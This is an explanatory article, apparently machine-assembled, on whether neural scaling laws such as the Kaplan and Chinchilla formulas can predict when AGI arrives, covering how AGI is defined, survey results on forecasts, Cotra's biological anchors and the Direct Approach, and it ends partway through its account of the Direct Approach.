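# Can Scaling Laws Predict When Artificial General Intelligence Will Arrive?

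## What is a scaling law, and what does it predict?

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a machine-learning model's error to the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers derive it by fitting a curve to the results of many training runs. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The error of these models falls so regularly with scale that a developer can fit a curve to the results of small models and estimate the error of a far more expensive one before paying to train it.

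If AI's abilities followed computing power along a known curve, forecasters could use estimates of how fast computing power grows to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI here means AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Scaling Laws*, an undated blog post signed by Jamie, notes that these curves typically apply when training and test data come from the same distribution, but people probably use chatbots for many things far outside it. Any quantitative prediction of where and when AGI emerges would have to account for that.

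### Loss and perplexity

A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

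The loss measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the next three tokens in a passage are "cat", "up" and "a", and the model gave them probabilities of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The losses are 1.39, 2.08 and 0.69, with an average of 1.39. Raising e to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity, which is 4 here. This means that the model was, on average, as unsure as someone picking at random among four equally likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions. A loss of zero would require complete certainty about every next token, which is impossible for real text because the writer could often have continued in more than one way.

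Loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how the software splits that text into pieces, so a model with a loss of 1.8 at one company isn't necessarily better than a model with a loss of 1.9 at another.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports on training models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5% whether the model was small or large. Using ten times the compute cut it by about 11%.

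Those laws could not all hold indefinitely, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated where they would contradict each other. Their recipe for allocating compute called for so little extra data that, beyond a certain amount of compute, the compute law predicted a lower loss than the data law allowed. They put that point at roughly 9 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, give or take a factor of ten, and a loss of about 1.7. By 2022, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with nearly that much compute. The recipe turned out to be wrong, so loss did not stop falling at that point.

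Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, corrected it at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) traces this form to Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019). L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because the text itself is unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the network's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training it on finite data for a finite time. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the exponents α and β set how fast each shrinks as N and D grow.

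The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 (later researchers refitted the data and got somewhat different ones). Here they are applied to Gopher and to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their conclusions:

| | Parameters | Tokens | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
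| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

The two models took about the same amount of compute to train. Gopher was four times larger but was trained on too little data for its size, and the formula predicts that Chinchilla should perform better. Chinchilla did have the lower perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, 7.16 against 7.75, though Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its larger training set may have contained some of the test text.

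Note how little room the formula leaves. Of Chinchilla's 1.94, only about 0.25 is reducible at all.

### The best loss for a given budget

Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), is roughly C = 6ND, because each of the model's N parameters takes part in about six operations for each of the D training tokens. Two of these make the prediction and four work out the correction. If compute is fixed, a bigger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

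The best split is the point where moving a little compute from data to parameters, or back, gains nothing. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Combined with the budget, this makes the best model size grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). Put either back into its penalty term and the same power of C comes out, so the whole reducible loss follows a single power law:

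L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the Chinchilla constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving the reducible loss takes roughly 90 times the compute. For a model like Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the total loss from 1.94 to about 1.81 and the perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1. Under this scaling law, perplexity cannot fall below 5.4.

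Kaplan and colleagues give a compute exponent of 0.050 rather than 0.154, mostly because they fitted the total loss without a floor term, whereas 0.154 describes only the loss above the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed published exponents and found that nearly all studies without a floor term report values near 0.05.

The two groups disagreed mainly about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the adjustments made during training), which Kaplan and colleagues had not matched to the length of each run. Most of the earlier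 models were also much smaller. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, point to tuning as the general cause. Small models are so sensitive to their training settings that the researchers found a clear law only after trying 64 configurations at each size, and an accurate one only after trying 256.

The Chinchilla work produced a rule of thumb for "compute-optimal" training of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the rule is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

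### What laboratories do with the curves

Developers mostly use scaling laws to avoid expensive mistakes. They can usually afford only one training run at the largest size, so they use curves fitted to smaller runs to help choose its design. *ArchSpace* (2026) uses fitted laws to choose model size, number of tokens, learning rate and batch size. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula separately to three network designs and projects how many tokens each would need to reach the same loss. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) uses small runs to predict how the proportions of different kinds of training data will affect large ones.

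OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known successful prediction from a scaling law. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict, with high accuracy, GPT-4's final loss on internal code kept out of the training data. This extrapolation across four orders of magnitude is good evidence that the method works when one team controls the training recipe.

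Other extrapolations are less accurate. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta, 2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to a grid of its own training runs and then predicted three larger ones, with an average error of 5.2%. Adding one exponent, so that model size and data interact, cut the error to 0.7%, although on a second dataset the same change barely helped with the most distant runs. A 5% error is large because 5% of Chinchilla's loss is 0.1, and by the formula above, lowering the loss by that much would take about thirty times the compute.

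The floor E is especially hard to estimate. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the same law to independent samples of small runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, because each sample gave a different estimate of E. Forecasts far beyond existing models depend most on this estimate.

There is no accepted theory of how far a fitted scaling law can be extrapolated. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that without one it was difficult to know when to trust their laws, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason for the power law as unclear.

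### From a curve to a date

Even a perfect scaling curve would predict only the error on held-out text of the same kind as the training text, as a function of scale. Caballero and colleagues call this an "upstream" measurement, and they call measurements on new data or tasks "downstream." The formula has no variable for tasks or time, and no human score to compare against.

On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The loss formula could not have predicted that 7.6-point difference, or that Chinchilla would do worse than Gopher in four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this limitation, and compared the loss to aggregate economic growth, which can be smooth without indicating which technologies drive it.

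To get from the curve to a dated forecast of AGI, someone has to supply a chain of estimates:

1. The inputs available at a given date: compute, data, and the quality of training methods.
2. The loss that a model trained with those inputs will reach.
3. The abilities that go with that loss, as measured on tests.
4. The rate of success on the tasks that people bring to AI in actual use, weighted by how often each occurs or how much it matters.
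5. A threshold, meaning the rate of success, and the range of work, that would count as AGI.

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its training inputs. Any further link, such as the one from loss to the ability to complete a task, needs its own evidence and may be abrupt. The Interconnects newsletter essay *How scaling changes model behavior* illustrates this with arithmetic from chip manufacturing. A process of 1,000 steps succeeds 36.8% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each step is 99.99% reliable. If long tasks behave like that, a small improvement in prediction could turn a task that a model usually fails into one it usually completes, and the smooth loss curve would not show the change coming. The essay expresses optimism that loss will keep falling, but describes the leap from there to AGI as fiction.

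Many forecasts skip the middle of the chain. They estimate directly how much training compute AGI would require, then convert that figure into a date:

years = log₁₀(required compute / present compute) / (orders of magnitude gained per year)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. As a made-up example, suppose the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP, AGI requires 10²⁹, and the leading runs grow by 0.6 orders of magnitude (about fourfold) a year. The gap is three orders of magnitude, which would take 3 / 0.6 = 5 years to close. Forecasters often use "effective compute" instead, which multiplies raw compute by the gains from better methods and data, so software progress also shortens the predicted wait.

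Because the estimated date depends on the logarithm of the compute AGI requires, it is fairly insensitive to errors in that requirement. If AGI needs ten times more compute than in the example, the date slips by only 1.7 years. An error of a factor of a million, which is not absurd for a quantity that nobody has measured, moves it by ten years. Halving the growth rate, from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, doubles the wait from five years to ten.

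The same calculation works for a target loss. With an exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, or 3.3 years at the assumed pace. With an exponent of 0.12, it takes about 320 times the compute, or 4.2 years. So even an uncertain exponent gives a usable range of dates for reaching a given loss, provided that compute keeps growing at that pace. To predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster would also have to know which loss to aim at, and scaling laws don't specify it.

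## What has to be specified before AGI can have a date?

A forecaster has to decide what the finished system should be able to do before choosing a target loss or amount of compute. Some prominent forecasts don't specify this. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that the review doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear what would make the prediction right or wrong. Benaich did grade the previous year's ten predictions, marking two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

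A dated claim about AGI is complete only if it names:

- the tasks that the system must be able to do
- how much each task counts
- what counts as success, and how often the system must succeed
- which people to compare it with, and what tools those people may use
- how much money and time it may spend on each task

Any of these can change the date. For example, depending on the last two items, a system that drafts contracts as well as an average lawyer, but costs fifty times the lawyer's fee, has either reached the target or is still years away from it.

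### Average score and tail score

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) puts this into mathematical form. It defines a system as AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over them (the weights), a way of scoring performance, and a budget for computing, memory, time and tools. Majumdar lists nine requirements, including transfer between tasks and obedience to constraints, but breadth matters most for dates.

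A simple measure of breadth is the average score, where wᵢ is the weight of task i and sᵢ is the system's score on it:

average score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

Majumdar's breadth requirement is stricter. It allows the system to do badly only on a small share δ of the work:

tail score = the highest θ such that tasks with sᵢ ≥ θ carry at least 1 − δ of the weight

As a made-up example, suppose there are only five kinds of work, and a score is the share of attempts that a paying client would accept. A system needs a score of 0.80 to pass, and δ is 10%.

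| Work | Share of all work | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 30% | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Writing software | 25% | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Analyzing data | 20% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Running long projects | 15% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Answering customers | 10% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Average score | | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Tail score | | 0.50 | 0.81 |

System A has the higher average and passes the average test, but it fails the tail test because it scores at least 0.80 on only 85% of the work and the test requires 90%. System B passes both tests, although it scores lower on almost everything. If A's score on long projects rose by 0.05 a year, A would take another six years to pass the tail test.

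### How fragile is the label?

Now suppose long projects make up 10% of all work instead of 15%, and report writing takes up the difference. System A then passes the tail test with no change in its abilities.

Majumdar proves a general version of this in the other direction. Take any distribution of tasks and shift some weight onto a task that the system fails. With enough extra weight, the failures exceed δ and the system loses the label. Majumdar concludes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can do this, but the proof only covers shifts larger than δ. If δ is 10%, that means moving more than a tenth of all the weight, which isn't small. (The paper's theorem on robustness has a similar gap: it treats any failures at all as a violation, although the definition permits a share δ of them.)

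The shift required is the system's margin, which is δ minus the share of work it already fails. With δ at 10%, a system that fails 9% of the work loses the label after a shift of just over one percentage point. System B could lose the label only if someone added a task that it fails, because no reweighting of these five tasks would be enough.

A system that improves gradually has almost no margin on the day it first qualifies, which is the day forecasters are trying to predict, so small disagreements about the weights move the date. How far they move it depends on how fast AI is improving at the work it still fails. A difference of five percentage points in weight delayed System A by six years because it was improving slowly at long projects. If it had been improving at them by 0.30 a year, the delay would have been one year.

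### Are AGI timelines "category errors"?

Majumdar calls AGI timelines "category errors", arguing that there is no moment at which a system becomes AGI independently of any task distribution. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, which the paper also states: a date has no formal meaning without a task distribution and a way of scoring. A forecaster who supplies both can ask in which year a system will first score 0.80 on 90% of a given list of tasks. That is an ordinary question about the future, even if the answer is "never". Economists similarly forecast when unemployment will fall below 4%, although that date depends on how statisticians define unemployment.

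Majumdar also uses Rice's theorem, a classic result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program could inspect any system's code and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. Graders can still check a forecast by testing the system on a random sample of the listed tasks. If the pass rate is near 90%, about 900 tasks are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Majumdar shows that no finite sample could settle whether a system is AGI for every possible distribution of tasks at once, but the graders need an answer for only one distribution.

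Fixing the distribution means that someone has to choose a list of tasks, and the date then applies only to that list. The list will also go out of date, since people will do more of whatever AI makes cheap, drop other work and invent tasks that nobody thought of in 2026. If forecasters freeze the list, their prediction may come true for an economy that no longer exists, but if they keep updating it, they change what they are predicting. Either way, "general" loses some of its ordinary meaning, which includes coping with tasks that nobody listed.

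A definition of AGI can avoid choosing weights by requiring success on every task. Majumdar shows that the lowest average a system can get under any weighting equals its score on its worst task, so a system that passes every task passes under every weighting. But one task that systems keep failing can delay the date indefinitely.

### Definitions in use

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND use the common "most economically valuable work" definition of AGI and add that the system must match people in many different fields. They acknowledge that this kind of definition leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

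Other forecasters are more specific. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and "full automation of labor". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that answered a detailed question about AGI in April and May 2026. The AI Futures Project's forecasters write in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that they "basically abandon the term" AGI, and they predict several narrower milestones instead.

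| Milestone | Work required | Human comparison | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (Sarma and colleagues) | Most economically valuable work | Human level | Not stated |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At most five times the cost of human labor |
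| Automated Coder (AI Futures Project) | All coding at a leading AI developer | The developer's human coders, working without AI | 5% of the developer's compute |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR (AI Futures Project) | All AI research and development | The top human researcher | 1% of the developer's compute for research judgment, 5% for coding |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (AI Futures Project) | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in practice, 95% of US remote jobs | Top human experts | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare |

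The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is among the most complete, and it usefully fixes the human baseline at 2025. Without a fixed year, the test of beating "human workers" may get harder every year, because professionals increasingly work with AI. But the definition still doesn't specify whether "90% of tasks" means 90% of the entries on a list, of the hours worked or of the pay.

The panel's headline date of 2050 is the median date if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would see only a 40% chance by 2050, rising to 50% some years later.

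The AI Futures Project forecasts a different milestone, the SAR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026 all of these forecasters expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This doesn't directly contradict the panel's 2050, because the panel's AGI must be commercially available and competent at all office jobs. A SAR could exist inside one company and still be worse than good professionals at some of those jobs.

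Forecasts with a lower bar can give earlier dates even when they agree with other forecasts about progress. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) projects that, if recent trends persist, leading language models will complete most text-based work tasks with 88% to 97% success by 2030. Success here means work of "minimally sufficient" quality, which is a much lower standard than outperforming nine out of ten professionals.

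Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that defines AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs. It uses adapted psychological tests to compare AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%. The results for each area help identify gaps, such as GPT-5's poor long-term memory. But a score of 57% doesn't mean that a system can do 57% of jobs, since a job may depend on an ability the system lacks. To predict a date for economically useful AGI from these results, a forecaster would still have to work out which abilities each task needs.

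### 2047 or 2116?

The 2023 survey shows how much wording can matter. Grace and colleagues told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They defined full automation of labor as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both, they asked respondents to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury duty, and to consider "feasibility, not adoption".

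The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. This 69-year gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist largely of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation, or soon will. The 10% dates, 2027 and 2037, were only ten years apart.

Different people answered the two questions, 1,714 for HLMI and 774 for full automation, so the gap doesn't show individuals contradicting themselves. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, but they note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the full automation question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers,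 surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a hard case just beforehand might well have led them to give later dates.

The survey explicitly excluded adoption, so the gap does not measure a delay between invention and use. Sarma and colleagues misread it that way when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". They also give two definitions of HLMI, one covering every task and the other "most human professions", which could be met decades apart.

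Even with the definition held fixed, the form of the question made a large difference. People asked for the year by which HLMI would be 50% likely put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by set years gave answers that implied 34 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the HLMI and full-automation answers into one forecast. That is reasonable if both questions describe the same event, but the combined date would be an average over two wordings, and no respondent was asked about that date.

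These 2023 figures are also three years old, so they are better evidence of how wording affects a forecast than of what researchers expect now. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a 2024 wave of the survey under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Capability, deployment and social effects

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people commonly call the arrival of AGI. *Capability* arrives when a system can first do the work, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products or workflows include that capability. *Societal transformation* begins when it measurably affects things like productivity, employment or national security. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

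The delay between these events is hard to estimate from history. Sector-wide productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that very capable AI might speed up its own deployment.

Members of the public also seem to distinguish between what AI can do and what will happen to their own work. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then. Among Anthropic's own staff, 91% expected the former and more than half expected the latter.

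Large social effects might come before AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that it would be at least a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity. The same panel's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From AGI to ASI* that there may be no single step change. If progress keeps accelerating past human level, they expect a series of transformations across science and technology. In either case, a date for AGI would be little help in predicting when most of the change happens.

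Some policy frameworks define AGI by a threshold on an input, such as training compute. Forecasters could predict when systems will reach that threshold from compute trends alone, without a loss curve or a list of tasks. But as Sarma and colleagues point out, the same input can produce different capabilities, so crossing the threshold wouldn't show that a system could do anyone's job.

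## How have scaling laws been turned into dates so far?

To turn a trend in compute into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much compute the finished system will take to train. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the amount in 2020 by comparison with the human brain. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI estimated it in 2023 from the loss curve of language models.

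Both were forecasting "transformative AI" rather than AGI. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defines this by its effect on the world rather than its ability, as software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. She measures that impact by economic growth, which must become ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

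### Biological anchors

Cotra asked in which year a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 explainer, lays out her steps. She took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, then made six estimates of how much compute an equivalent would take to train with the methods of 2020. She called these estimates biological anchors and weighted them by plausibility:

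| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-scale network, with a horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-level processing, with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-scale network, with a horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
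| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-scale network, with a horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. Some inputs are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight partly because it implied that game-playing systems of the time already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

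The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight, and they are where scaling laws come in. Their basic calculation is

training compute = compute per subjective second × horizon length × number of training examples

A subjective second is the time a model needs to process as much as a person takes in during one second, which for reading is three or four words. Cotra based the first factor on the brain and the third mostly on Kaplan and colleagues' results, from which she estimated that the number of examples grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters.

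The horizon length is how much data a model has to process before anyone can tell whether a change to it made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is about one subjective second. For running a company, it might be months, because decisions take that long to show results. For a fixed number of examples, training compute is proportional to the horizon length. With illustrative values of 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 10¹⁴ examples, a horizon of 30,000 seconds (a little over eight hours) gives 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the middle of the medium-horizon anchor.

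Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. She had no trend to extrapolate it from, and her range was one second to one billion seconds.

She then projected when someone could pay for all this. She assumed that:

- the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude
- better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit
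- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy

Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. When she released the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that its numbers were "very much in flux".

Cotra's calculation barely distinguished between kinds of work. Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially scientific research, and used a single model size and horizon length to represent all of it. The calculation didn't weight tasks and couldn't represent a model that was excellent at programming but poor at managing a project.

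### The 2022 revision

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%.

Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems could help automate everything else. This easier target allowed a smaller model and a shorter horizon. She had expected long horizons mainly because she had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently, and she no longer thought the first one would need to.

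She also gave significant weight to simply scaling up a language model to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds for the old short-horizon anchor. She found that her 2020 estimate of how much compute a dollar buys was nearly ten times too low.

The Chinchilla result pushed the other way, because it implied that data should grow in proportion to parameters, not as their 0.8 power. Cotra fixed the size of the model by reference to the brain and then asked how much data it needed, so a law that calls for more data per parameter raised her estimate of the training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found a way to reach any given loss with less compute, so a forecaster aiming at a fixed loss would have taken the same paper as a reason to expect AI sooner.

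### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejects the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that the compute needed for AGI depends on how much its builders know about making minds, and that almost nothing is known about how the required compute changes with that knowledge. A good forecast of computing power therefore doesn't yield a good forecast of when AGI will arrive.

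His main precedent is a 1988 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010. They did so in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

Yudkowsky also points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation looks more reasonable only because people understand less about how they use it. He also notes that Cotra's median was thirty years away, which fits "Platt's law", the rule that forecasts of strong AI always put it thirty years away.

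In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) of Open Philanthropy repeats his defense of a more modest reading of the report, which he had already made in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He argues that training a huge network by brute force is one expensive route to transformative AI, and that by the time someone can afford it, someone will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. The anchors therefore give a soft upper bound on the date, even if the first transformative system looks nothing like a neural network of 2020. On Platt's law, Karnofsky notes that his median was forty years away, while other people who had used the report had medians of fifteen years or less.

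This reply works only if the brute-force route would succeed, and Yudkowsky doubted that. He expected a scaled-up GPT to mostly stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That guess now looks wrong, because models kept improving well past GPT-4. Their progress isn't a perfect test of scaling alone, since developers also added reinforcement learning and let models reason for longer before answering. But it removes his most specific reason for thinking that the bound would fail.

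The bounding argument also creates a problem for its defenders, because if 2052 was the middle of a distribution for an upper bound, it wasn't a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra treated it as a rough central estimate because she thought other errors pushed in the opposite direction, but she didn't calculate how far the errors would cancel out.

### The error in the growth rate

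Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's largest error came from underestimating how fast effective compute would grow, not from her assumptions about the brain. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared her assumptions, and those of a later model by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data. Both models assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

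The forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but the forecast of algorithmic progress was too low. Cotra had assumed about 1.3-fold a year, while the data showed 3.0-fold. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000.

Her figure came mainly from one study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress than this because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow benchmarks than they would on a transformative task. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

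A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is 11.5 orders of magnitude short of the medium-horizon anchor. Closing that gap would take until 2041 at 3.6-fold growth a year, but only until 2031 at 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median was later than 2041, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, which also allows for AI speeding up research, he got 2030.

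At the end of 2026, Cotra's median of 2052 looks about twenty years too late by her own method. Sarma and colleagues similarly report that forecasts based on compute now center on the 2030s. This supports her decision to track effective compute, but it hardly tests the anchors. Nobody has trained a model with anything like 10³⁴ FLOP, so the new date relies on that figure as heavily as the old one did. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that the anchors may be near a plausible value by luck.

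The retrospective goes too far in ruling out the shortest horizons on the grounds that AI can already do tasks that take people a few seconds. Cotra's horizon length describes how soon useful feedback arrives during training, not how long a task the trained model can complete. A model trained only on short horizons might handle long tasks well, in which case the anchors that require less training compute would be right.

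### The Direct Approach

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a method that Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, which doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. It starts from the fact that language models are trained to imitate human text. If an expert can't tell a model's output from a skilled person's, the model must be at least about as competent as that person. The paper then uses the loss curve to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that passes this test.

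The link between loss and detection is exact for an ideal judge. A model's expected loss on human text has two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence of the model from the text

The entropy corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, corresponds to the reducible loss.

Imagine a judge who knows both sets of probabilities and is reading a passage one token at a time. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds that a person wrote the passage by the probability of that token in human text, divided by its probability under the model. If a person did write it, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by exactly the KL divergence. Starting from even odds, the number of tokens the judge needs is therefore roughly

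tokens = ln(target odds) / reducible loss

Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.247 nats per token (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Odds of 10 to 1 require ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so an ideal judge would reach those odds in about nine tokens, which is less than a sentence.

Strictly, loss measures the evidence in a passage that a person wrote, not one that the model wrote, though the two amounts become similar as the model's writing gets closer to human text.

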